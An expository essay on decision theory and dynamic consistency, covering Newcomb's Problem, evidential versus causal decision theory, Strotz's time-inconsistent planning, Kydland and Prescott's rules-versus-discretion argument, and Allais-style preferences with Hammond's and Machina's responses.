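# Dynamic consistency as a test of decision theories: agents who one-box and eat vanilla ice cream

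## Newcomb's Problem, two ways of calculating expected utility, and the difference between a plan and a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. Its two leading theories disagree about a small family of puzzles, and some people answer these puzzles in a way that fits neither theory but that they would have committed to beforehand. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends such people, who take one box in Newcomb's Problem and eat vanilla ice cream in a converse case, Newcomb's Soda. He bases his defence on dynamic consistency, which is roughly agreement between what an agent would plan in advance and what it then chooses.

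### Expected utility

Both theories start from expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose that passing adds 100 to her utility, that studying subtracts 10, and that her chance of passing is 80% if she studies and 30% if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of (0.8 × 90) + (0.2 × −10) = 70, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so she should study.

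One act dominates another if it gives a better result in every possible state of the world. Dominance is a safe guide only where the act makes no difference to the state. Studying changes whether she is likely to pass, so she can't use dominance to argue that she should not bother because the effort is wasted whether she is going to pass or fail. Much of the disagreement between the two theories is about what "makes no difference" ought to mean.

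A coin shows the ambiguity. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. Heads on the next toss is now more probable than before, because the coin may well favour heads, but the toss that has already happened does nothing to the one that follows. It is evidence without being a cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the agent expects the outcome to be, given the news that it performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what the agent expects them to bring about, holding fixed whatever they cannot affect. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put both rules into one notation, which comes to this:

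```
EDT:   V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)
CDT:   U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K)     Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)
```

A is the act under evaluation. K is a full description of the facts that the act cannot affect, such as the contents of a box sealed yesterday, and C is a description of the facts it can affect. Pr stands for the agent's degrees of belief, so Pr(K | A) is the probability the agent gives K, assuming that it does A. The function u gives the utility of the outcome that K, C and A jointly produce, and each Σ sums over all the possibilities. The letters V and U come from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in getting the agent what it wants.

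The inner sum is the same in both lines. It works out how well the act would go if the fixed facts were K. The outer sum then averages over the different things K might be, and this is the only place where the theories part: EDT weights each K by its probability given the act, CDT by its probability full stop. (CDT has other formulations. Gibbard and Harper worked with the probabilities of statements of the form "if I were to do A, such-and-such would be the case". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold, and they agree about Newcomb's Problem.)

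Either weighting can seem obvious. An agent who wants to know how much it would get from doing A cares only about the worlds in which it does A, and the probability of K in those worlds is Pr(K | A). But A has no effect on K, so it seems odd to let A change K's probability. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis about EDT but not that Newcomb's Problem proves it, since the right answer there is still disputed and other theories give the same answer as EDT without taking news into account.

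### Newcomb's Problem with a 90% predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast the choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know the forecast.

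| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick spoke only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Later writers often settle on an accuracy of 90%, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, do, and count a dollar as a unit of utility. For an evidential agent the sums are then:

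- one box: (0.9 × $1,000,000) + (0.1 × $0) = $900,000
- two boxes: (0.1 × $1,001,000) + (0.9 × $1,000) = $101,000

So an evidential agent takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were much less than 90% accurate. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, shows that one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. EDT still puts one-boxing ahead at that accuracy, by $600,000 to $401,000, and Neal suspects that plenty of real people would also take one box.

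A causal agent calculates differently, because the contents of the opaque box are among the facts K that no choice can now alter. Let p be the agent's probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p. This is dominance reasoning again. The causal theorist holds that it is sound here but was not sound for the student, because studying influences the exam result.

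How the states are labelled affects whether one act dominates the other. Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. For each act, EDT gives the same expected utility under both labellings. The causal theorist must use the original columns, because states have to be outside the agent's control, and once the prediction has been made, the agent's choice determines whether it was correct. Schmidtz and Wright side with the causal theorist as long as the agent knows that its choice has no influence on the box. If the agent cannot rule out such influence, they think it has reason to take only the opaque box.

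The evidential calculation can use the 90% figure only if it is right for this agent, given everything she knows about herself, and not merely the predictor's average over the public. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so the predictor's record is no evidence of what she would get by one-boxing, and the theories no longer conflict. A genuine Newcomb's Problem needs an agent who cannot work out the prediction in this way.

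Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's Problem for fifty-seven years without reaching a consensus. Neal favours taking both boxes in any version that people could actually build. The exception is a predictor that simulates the agent's thoughts so closely that the agent cannot tell whether it is the real participant or the simulation. Neal argues that CDT itself supports one-boxing in that case, because the agent's choice may be what causes the prediction.

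### Chewing gum, and Nozick's question

If Newcomb's Problem embarrasses CDT, there are cases that embarrass EDT. In Yudkowsky's version, a medical study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. Then another study finds the reason. Most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, which makes people prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. The gum itself kills the bacteria responsible. The death rates are:

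| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

A causal agent treats the gene as one of the fixed facts K. Chewing gum cuts its risk by ten percentage points if it has the gene and by three if it does not, so the agent chews gum.

To get EDT's answer one also needs to know how common the gene is in each group, which the table leaves open. Suppose that 90% of chewers have it and 10% of non-chewers do. Then the chance of death given that one chews is (0.9 × 89%) + (0.1 × 8%) = 80.9%, and given that one abstains it is (0.1 × 99%) + (0.9 × 11%) = 19.8%. Deciding to chew is dreadful news, so the evidential agent gives up a substance that would have protected it. (Yudkowsky's overall rates for the two groups, 90% and 10%, fall just outside what the table permits, since no mixture of 89% and 8% reaches 90%. The slip does not affect the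 argument.)

This type of case is known as Solomon's Problem, after an example of Gibbard and Harper's in which King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife. Kings who do so tend to lose their thrones, but only because an ignoble bearing both provokes revolts and disposes kings to send for other men's wives. In a better-known version, the smoking lesion, a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky avoided that example because smoking really does cause cancer, and readers find it hard to reason as though it did not.

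Some evidential theorists deny that their theory gives the bad advice. They say the gene must work through something, presumably a craving that the agent can notice. Once she has noticed it, chewing gives her no further evidence about the gene, so EDT permits her to chew. The drawback of this "tickle defence", Yudkowsky points out, is that its own proponents believe it also leads an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. A related difficulty arises from *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), which diagrams the smoking lesion with arrows from the lesion to smoking and to cancer. If everyone followed EDT or CDT strictly, and the lesion did not affect their theories or beliefs, it could not influence who smokes. The correlation must therefore come from people who decide in some other way, and a careful evidential agent might well ask whether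 it applies to her.

Still, most people who hear about the gum think that one should chew it, and many of the same people would take one box. Nozick noticed this tension from the start. One case in the 1969 paper, as Schmidtz and Wright retell it, concerns Joe, who does not know which of two men is his father. One of the men died of an inheritable disease that goes along with a leaning towards academic life. Joe would prefer to be an academic but considers athletics, because choosing athletics would make it less likely that he is the sick man's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis. Nozick, a two-boxer, therefore asked one-boxers what difference between Newcomb's Problem and cases like Joe's could justify going against dominance in the first and following it in the second. Nozick did not think the matter would be settled if they had no answer, because anyone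 who uses a clear case like Joe's to argue for two-boxing must also explain why Newcomb's Problem is less clear.

Gibbard and Harper's answer was that the smoking lesion and Newcomb's Problem have the same structure, but Sjölander's diagrams suggest otherwise. In the smoking lesion, nothing about how a person decides can affect the lesion. In Newcomb's Problem, Sjölander draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the forecast, since a good predictor may pick up signs of how the agent thinks. Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should want a whole population to follow. With accurate beliefs and a good enough predictor, CDT does better only if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box forecast by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is a tenth of a percentage point with the usual sums.

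A causal theorist can accept this arithmetic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the position, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, and still be irrational to one-box when the time comes. This reply depends on distinguishing what an agent should arrange beforehand from what it should do once it faces the boxes.

### Plans, choices and precommitment

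Plans and choices also differ in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) entry describes someone who wants to save for a decent retirement. From a distance, she clearly prefers saving to spending. But each time an opportunity to save comes close, she prefers one more small indulgence and puts off saving until next time. She may reach old age without the money she always meant to have.

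Her *plan* specifies what she will do at each point where she may have to choose. In this case, she plans to put some money aside every payday. Her *in-the-moment choice* is the act she selects when payday has come, using the beliefs and values she has then, and she chooses to spend. If she knows this about herself, she can use *precommitment*, an earlier step that fixes a later act so that she can no longer reconsider it. For instance, she might sign a contract under which her employer pays part of every salary into a pension she cannot touch.

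An agent is dynamically consistent when the plan it judges best in advance matches the acts it judges best as each choice arrives. The saver is inconsistent even with the pension contract, because on payday she would still rather have the cash and the contract only stops her from getting it. Departing from a routine is not inconsistent if the plan allowed for it, as when a saver planned all along to skip a month if the roof leaked. The plan also need not be wise, so a spendthrift who always meant to squander the money, and does, is dynamically consistent.

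The saver abandons her plan because her preferences change. In Newcomb's Problem, the agent's preference for money stays the same throughout, yet his plan and his choice can still differ. Yudkowsky imagines people who can make resolutions that they are certain to carry out. A causal agent with this ability, thinking ahead before the predictor has examined him, would resolve to take only one box, because the resolution would help cause the prediction that fills it. Without this ability, he reaches the boxes uncommitted and takes both.

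## 1955 to 1977: Plans that are later abandoned, from personal saving to government policy

Economists were studying abandoned plans fourteen years before Nozick published Newcomb's Problem. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who picks the consumption plan that looks best today but stays free to reconsider it. He concluded that she generally would not keep to the plan, even if her means and desires turned out as she had expected.

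### Strotz's model

The person has a fixed stock of wealth, K, to use up between date 0 and date T. There is no risk, and the stock earns no interest. Standing at date τ, she ranks consumption plans by the quantity

```
Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt        where  ∫ C(t) dt = K
```

C(t) is how much she consumes at date t, and u is the enjoyment she gets from it then. The discount function λ gives the weight she puts on that enjoyment today. It depends only on t − τ, the time between the present and the date of consumption, and enjoyment now has a weight of 1.

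Strotz used λ only for the effect of a date's closeness to the present. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday or because the day is close. The birthday belongs in u because its importance stays the same as the day approaches, whereas the effect of closeness grows. Earlier theories did not need to separate the two because they treated the present date as fixed.

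At date 0 she wants the best plan for the whole period. An extra unit of consumption brings less enjoyment the more she already has at that date, so she should move consumption towards the dates where one more unit is worth most to her until the discounted marginal utility is the same at every date. This is λ(t) times the enjoyment from one more unit at t. If her enjoyment is the logarithm of her consumption C, one more unit is worth 1/C, so her consumption at each date must be proportional to that date's weight, λ(t). With weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.5 for delays of 0, 1 and 2 periods, and 210 units in total, she plans to consume 100, 60 and 50.

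After she consumes her 100, she has 110 units left at date 1. Date 1 is now the present, with a weight of 1, and date 2 is one period away, with a weight of 0.6. If she works out the best plan again, she will divide the 110 units in those proportions, with 68.75 for date 1 and 41.25 for date 2, instead of the 60 and 50 she had planned.

She would confirm the old plan only if the weight of date 2 relative to date 1 were the same at date 0 and date 1. It fell from 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, to 0.6. Strotz proved that the relative weights of all future dates stay constant only if λ falls by the same proportion in every period, so that λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. This is exponential discounting, which Strotz called the harmony case.

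A choice between two rewards shows the same thing. She can have 100 units of enjoyment at date 1 or 130 at date 2, and she can choose at date 0 or date 1.

| Discounting | Chooses at | Value of 100 at date 1 | Value of 130 at date 2 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1, 0.6, 0.5 | date 0 | 60 | 65 | 130 |
| Weights 1, 0.6, 0.5 | date 1 | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| Constant factor of 0.8 | date 0 | 80 | 83.2 | 130 |
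| Constant factor of 0.8 | date 1 | 100 | 104 | 130 |

With the first set of weights, she plans to wait but then takes the 100. With a constant factor of 0.8, she plans to wait and does. With a constant factor of 0.7, she would also be consistent, because she would take the 100 whenever she was asked.

Strotz suspected that most people are born with discount functions that drop steeply at first and then level off, like the weights 1, 0.6 and 0.5. The evidence came from everyday observation. People resolve to start saving next month, and the United States Army attracted recruits by offering them leave from the day they enlisted. Strotz thought that upbringing teaches most people to behave as if they discounted at a constant rate, and called those who never learn this "spendthrifts".

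### Precommitment and consistent planning

Strotz did not think that abandoning the plan was irrational. If a plan is no longer the best one, the fact that it was best last year is no reason to follow it. But on this view, rationality does require her to foresee the conflict and take it into account, which she can do in two ways.

One strategy for people who expect to abandon their plans is precommitment. Strotz opened the paper with lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz's modern examples include insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, and his own choice to receive a nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, which lost him some interest. He thought people would precommit far more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Since they are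 not, they also value keeping their options open.

The other is *consistent planning*, in which she rejects every plan that she would not carry out and chooses the best of the rest. Suppose that the person in the table, with weights 1, 0.6 and 0.5, can also have 62 units of enjoyment immediately, at date 0. If she ignores her future change of mind, she turns this down, because 130 at date 2 is worth 65 to her. At date 1 she then takes the 100, which was worth only 60 from where she started. A consistent planner knows that she would never wait for the 130. She compares 62 with 60 and takes the 62. If she could bind herself to wait, she would give up as much as 3 units today to do it. (Later writers call the first of these people naive and the consistent planner sophisticated.)

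Strotz also tried to work out mathematically how a consistent planner would consume, and concluded that she would act as if she had an exponential discount function. According to *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007), the economist Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that this analysis was flawed. Economists kept the idea of consistent planning and went on to model it as a game between a person's successive selves.

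If a person is a series of selves, it is not obvious why the earliest should decide for the rest. Strotz compared such a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls an estate, dies within the year and leaves control to the next brother, who has his own favourites. Strotz saw no neutral standpoint from which to say what the family wants, and thought the ethical questions might be unanswerable. As a practical matter, he suggested trusting people's judgement about allocations that begin a couple of years ahead, when all the dates they are comparing are too distant to tempt them.

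A person who binds herself also need not have changing tastes. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2005) describes a consumer who buys an asset that she cannot sell early. In Strotz's explanation, her later self wishes she could spend the money. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that her preferences may stay the same throughout. She most prefers having no access to the money, then having access and spending it, and least prefers having access and struggling not to spend it. Both explanations predict the same choices. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's, the pension contract that the saver in the previous section might sign would serve her preferences on payday as well as beforehand. Choosing a locked account is therefore weak evidence that somebody is dynamically inconsistent.

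### Consistency without exponential discounting

Strotz's theorem often appears in a shorter form, that exponential discounting is the only consistent kind. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), for example, states it this way. The short form is correct if the weight on a future date depends only on how far away it is, as Strotz assumed. If the weight may also depend on the date itself, many other patterns are consistent. Tyson, who credits the point to a 1976 paper by Burness, gives the exact condition. Let δ(s, t) be the weight that a person at date t puts on enjoyment at date s. Her plans are consistent if and only if there is some function σ such that

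```
δ(s, t) = σ(s) / σ(t)
```

In other words, each date has its own weight, and as time passes she only rescales the weights so that the present counts as 1. Suppose the table's weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.5 belong to dates 0, 1 and 2 themselves, instead of to delays. At date 0 she prefers the 130, by 65 to 60, as before. At date 1 she divides by 0.6, which gives date 2 a weight of about 0.83. The 130 is now worth about 108 against 100, so she still prefers it, although her discounting is not exponential. Drouhin's *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (2017) extends the result to cases where one cannot separate a discount factor from enjoyment. The value of consuming something may vary freely with the amount and the date of consumption, as long as the date of the decision does not change the comparison.

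According to Drouhin, economists came to confuse consistency with another property, stationarity, because both had served as foundations for exponential discounting. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates the two and adds a third:

- *Stationarity* concerns a person's preferences at a single time. If she prefers $110 in five weeks to $100 in four, she also prefers $110 next week to $100 now.
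- *Time consistency* concerns one pair of payments that she considers at different times. If she prefers the $110 in week five today, she still prefers it when week four arrives.
- *Time invariance* means that her preferences do not depend on the calendar. She ranks "now or in a week" the same way in week four as she does today. (Yudkowsky later used a similar name for a condition on decision problems, which is a different matter.)

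Any two of consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. Suppose a person is consistent and time-invariant, and today she prefers $110 in week five to $100 in week four. Because she is consistent, she will still prefer the $110 in week four, when the choice is between $100 immediately and $110 a week later. Because she is time-invariant, she must also prefer $110 in a week to $100 immediately if offered that choice today, as stationarity requires. But if her preferences depend on the calendar, she can be consistent without being stationary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar case about when to drink wine. He thinks consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement, but stationarity has none.

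The distinction affects how one reads experiments. The usual evidence for inconsistency is that people who want $100 now rather than $110 next week will wait the extra week if both payments are a month away. This shows only that they violate stationarity, because nobody has asked them again a month later. Halevy asked students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $100 immediately and various amounts a week later, and between $100 in week four and various amounts in week five. In week four they made the second choice again. Of 117 students, 56 gave the same answer both times, and 15 of these 56 had violated stationarity at the start. The other 61 changed their answers, but 25 of them had satisfied stationarity at the start, so a single session would have missed their inconsistency. Only three students fitted the textbook account, in which people have a constant bias towards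 the present.

Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash on one of the two days and others did not at first trust the experimenter to pay later. Some researchers also object to using money in such experiments, because the theory is about when people enjoy things, not when they are paid. Even so, a reversal in one sitting does not establish that a person will abandon her plans.

### A government that cannot keep its promise

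In all of Strotz's cases, the later self weighs the same dates differently than the earlier self did. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that the best plan can fail even when nobody's tastes change. Their government has one fixed aim, which its citizens share, and it knows the effects of its policies. The problem arises because people act on what they expect the government to do later.

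Patents are their simplest example. Suppose an invention costs 10 to develop. With a patent, the inventor will earn 15 and buyers will gain 20. Without one, competitors will copy the invention, so buyers will gain 45 and the inventor will earn nothing. Before anyone has started work, the best policy is to promise patents. Inventors then go ahead, and society gains 35 less the development cost, or 25. Once the invention exists, the 10 is already spent, and refusing the patent yields 45 instead of 35, so a government that wants only the public good will refuse it. Inventors can foresee this, so they never start, and society gains nothing.

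Kydland and Prescott give the general argument for two periods. Let π1 and π2 be the government's policies, x1 and x2 the decisions that people make in each period, and S the welfare of society. People decide x1 partly by forecasting π2. The government has found the best π2 when a small change to it would bring no further gain, and that condition depends on when the government chooses:

```
Chosen in period 2:    ∂S/∂π2 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂π2) = 0

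Chosen in advance:     ∂S/∂π2 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂π2)
                         + (∂x1/∂π2) [ ∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂x1) ] = 0
```

The extra term in the second condition is the effect of the later policy on earlier decisions. For patents, ∂x1/∂π2 is the additional research that inventors do because they expect protection, and the bracket is what that research is worth to society. By period 2 no policy can change how much research was done, so a government choosing then leaves the term out. The two conditions agree only if people's earlier decisions do not respond to the later policy, or if those decisions do not affect welfare.

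Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice in each period, given what people have already done and that the government will choose the same way in future. The term can mislead, because a government with such a policy may still wish it had committed to a different one. They add that the bad result is not due to myopia, since the government considers the whole future each time it chooses. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for their Nobel prize, also rules out conflicting aims between government and citizens, and unforeseen shocks, as explanations.

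Strotz's consistent planning does not help this government. If it considers only the plans that it would carry out, its only option is to refuse patents, and nobody invents anything. It needs some form of precommitment, such as a patent law that it cannot easily repeal. The Academy traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to the same line of research. Reputation may also work where a government makes the same kind of choice many times. *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy* (2019) cites models by Robert Barro and David Gordon in which policymakers build a reputation. An agent who meets Newcomb's predictor only once cannot do this.

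### The comparison with Newcomb's Problem

The patent case already looks like Newcomb's Problem. Someone forecasts a choice, acts on the forecast, and leaves the chooser with a reason to do what the forecaster hoped it would not. The match is imperfect, because if inventors expect no protection, there is no invention and the government has nothing to decide. Kydland and Prescott's other main example, inflation, matches more closely. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than the public expected. Suppose that each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, that a point of unemployment matters twice as much as a point of inflation, and that the central bank can choose between no inflation and 5%. Measured against stable prices that everyone expected, the results are:

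| | Public expected stable prices | Public expected 5% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep prices stable | 0 | −10 |
| Inflate by 5% | +5 | −5 |

The four outcomes rank in the same order as in Newcomb's Problem, with stable prices in place of one-boxing. Inflating is better by 5 whatever the public expected, just as two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the predictor did. But a public that understands this will expect inflation, so the bank ends up with 5% inflation and no fewer people out of work, which is worse than if it had been unable to inflate. *Rational expectations of government policy* (Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter, 1982) was an early application of Newcomb's Problem to this kind of policy. In *An economic Newcomb problem*, Broome (1989) called the theory of rational expectations, which holds that people forecast as well as their information allows, "a perfect example of a practical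 Newcomb problem".

Applied to Newcomb's Problem, Kydland and Prescott's 1977 analysis implies that you should commit to one box if you can, and otherwise take both. This is the causal theorist's position, and the analysis doesn't settle the problem because it assumes the causal theorist's reasoning. Under their definition, the government treats everything people have already done as given, just as CDT treats the contents of the opaque box. A central bank that followed EDT might choose differently. If it thought that the public had reliably foreseen its choice, it would take keeping prices stable as a sign that the public had expected stable prices, and would compare 0 with −5. It would keep prices stable without any law to bind it, and its choice would agree with its plan.

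Whether the bank could reason like this depends on how the public makes its forecast. If people expect inflation only because governments in general tend to inflate, an unusual bank's own choice gives it no evidence about what they expected. Like Neal's philosophy student, who can work out the prediction before she chooses, such a bank should inflate according to both EDT and CDT.

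## 1976 to 1990: Consistency when outcomes are uncertain

The people in Strotz's model know from the start what their choices will lead to, so they never learn anything that could justify a change of plan. Most real plans have to allow for new information. A plan made under uncertainty lists an act for each thing the agent might find out, and she is dynamically consistent if she still prefers the listed act once she finds it out. Agents who maximise expected utility are dynamically consistent under conditions that are easy to overlook. Between 1976 and 1990, economists and philosophers argued about whether any other agents can be, and what they would have to give up.

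### Why expected-utility maximisers keep to their plans

Suppose that someone will look at the sky before leaving home and then decide whether to take an umbrella. She expects a dark sky with a probability of 40% and a clear one with 60%. Rain follows 70% of dark skies and 10% of clear ones. Carrying the umbrella costs her 2 units of utility, and getting wet costs her 10. She has four possible plans:

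| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | −2 |
| Never take it | −3.4 |
| Take it only if the sky is dark | −1.4 |
| Take it only if the sky is clear | −4 |

Her best plan is to take the umbrella only if the sky is dark. If she then sees a dark sky, taking it is worth −2 to her and going without is worth −7, so she takes it. If she sees a clear sky, taking it is worth −2 and going without is worth −1, so she leaves it at home. She does what she planned in both cases.

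This is no accident of the numbers. The expected utility of any such plan is

```
V(δ) = Σ_z Pr(z) Σ_s Pr(s | z) u(δ(z), s)
```

Here δ is the plan, z is something she may learn, δ(z) is the act the plan lists for z, and s is a state of the world, such as rain. The inner sum is the expected utility of δ(z) once she has learned z and updated by conditional probability, so her new probability for s is her old probability for s given z. The outer sum weights each of these expected utilities by the probability of learning z.

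If she has the best plan, she will not want to depart from it on seeing any evidence z to which she gave a positive probability. If she preferred another act at z, she could have written that act into the plan there and left the rest alone. This would have raised the total by Pr(z) times the improvement, so the original plan would not have been the best. She may want to depart from the plan on seeing evidence to which she gave a probability of zero, because what a plan lists there adds nothing to the total.

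The proof assumes that her tastes stay the same and that her act gives her no further evidence about s, since otherwise EDT and CDT would use different probabilities in the inner sum. She must also be able to combine plans. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explicitly assume that if two plans are available, so is a plan that follows the first for some possible pieces of evidence and the second for the others.

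Most importantly, the payoff after one piece of evidence must not depend on what the plan prescribes after another. Nobody pays her extra on clear mornings because she would carry an umbrella on dark ones. If somebody did, changing the act at one z would change the sum at another, and the best plan might include an act she would rather not perform when the time came. Since 2009, decision theorists have studied cases in which a predictor makes such payments. The chance of each piece of evidence, Pr(z), must not depend on the plan either.

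### The Allais gambles and the two pennies

People often have preferences that no expected-utility maximiser could have. The best-known examples descend from the economist Maurice Allais, who published the first in 1953. Yudkowsky uses these four gambles:

- A: a 33/34 chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing
- B: $2,400 for certain
- C: a 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing
- D: a 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing

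Many people prefer B to A and C to D. But C is just a 34% chance of playing A, and D is a 34% chance of playing B. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, preferring B to A means that u($2,400) is greater than 33/34 × u($2,500). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500), so someone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C. This holds however much they value each sum, so being cautious about money does not explain the pattern. Economists call it the common ratio effect, because C and D scale down the chances of winning in A and B by the same ratio, 34%.

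Yudkowsky describes a way to take money from someone who has these preferences. At noon an experimenter rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends with no prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05, the experimenter checks a switch. If it is set to Y, the player gets $2,400. If it is set to X, the experimenter rolls a 34-sided die and pays her $2,500 unless it lands on 34. The switch starts at Y. Before noon, the player is in effect choosing between C and D, so she pays a penny to move it to X. If the first die shows 34 or lower, she is then choosing between A and B, so she pays another penny to move it back. Either way, she ends up a penny or two poorer than if she had left the switch alone.

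A person can change a plan without being inconsistent. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, examine experiments that ask people for their preferences in advance and again later, when they may have learned something relevant. The player with the switch has also learned something, that the die showed 34 or less. But she chose X for exactly this case, because the switch's setting makes no difference in any other.

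One defence of her preferences appeals to regret. Winning nothing feels worse if you turned down a certain $2,400 than if you would probably have won nothing anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, the philosopher John Broome suggests including the regret in the description of the outcome, so that "nothing, after refusing a sure prize" differs from plain "nothing". Preferring B and C then no longer conflicts with expected utility. The entry raises the worry that one could excuse any violation of the theory in the same way. Regret also does not explain paying both pennies. If the player leaves the switch at X and loses on the second die, she will know that Y would have paid her $2,400. She can foresee this before noon, and if it bothers her enough, she should leave the switch at Y from the start.

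### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

The economist Peter Hammond argued, in a series of papers that began in 1976, that only expected-utility maximisers can be consistent in every such situation. The main statement is Hammond (1988), *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. It concerns decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events that end in consequences. The central step of the argument compares three trees:

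1. The agent chooses between C and D outright.
2. Someone rolls the hundred-sided die. If it shows 34 or less, the agent chooses between A and B.
3. The agent chooses between A and B outright.

Trees 1 and 2 offer the same consequences with the same probabilities. If only consequences matter, the agent should end up with the same prospects in both, so she should choose A in tree 2 if and only if she chooses C in tree 1. Once the die has fallen in tree 2, the rest of the tree is identical to tree 3, so she should choose the same in both. So she should choose C over D if and only if she chooses A over B. The same reasoning works for any gambles and probabilities, which gives the independence axiom: if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with some third gamble. Hammond added the premise that small changes in probability never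 cause abrupt changes in what is acceptable, and derived the whole of expected utility theory.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* recounts a similar argument that Howard Raiffa had made in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and anyone who draws a white ball may choose between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa asked whether this choice should depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and whether the answer you would announce at 8:55 should differ from the choice you would make at 9:05, after drawing a white ball. It seems natural to say no to both, but people with Allais's preferences cannot.

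Hammond assumes that a rule for choosing must cover every possible finite tree and always leave at least one acceptable option, so his argument has little force against someone who thinks that a rational agent may be unable to compare her options. He also requires anything that ought to affect a choice, including regret, to count as part of the consequences. That makes the premise that only consequences matter hard to deny, but an apparent violation may then show only that someone has described the consequences too crudely.

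The argument combines three principles. Writers have used their names in conflicting ways, and what Hammond called "consistency" is closest to the third:

- *Reduction*: only the overall chances of the consequences matter, not the number of stages in which chance operates.
- *Dynamic consistency*: the agent chooses at each point what she planned to choose there.
- *Separability*: the agent chooses at each point as she would if the remaining options were a new problem with no past.

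As Lotito shows, anyone who prefers both B and C must give up at least one of these. People who give up dynamic consistency can be exploited with the switch. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, proposed giving up separability instead. The usual argument assumes that at 12:05 the player ignores the 66% chance of getting nothing, because it has passed. Machina thought that a risk she has already run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant, so she should judge her options at 12:05 as parts of the whole gamble she accepted before noon. She is then still choosing between C and D, so she leaves the switch at X and keeps her second penny.

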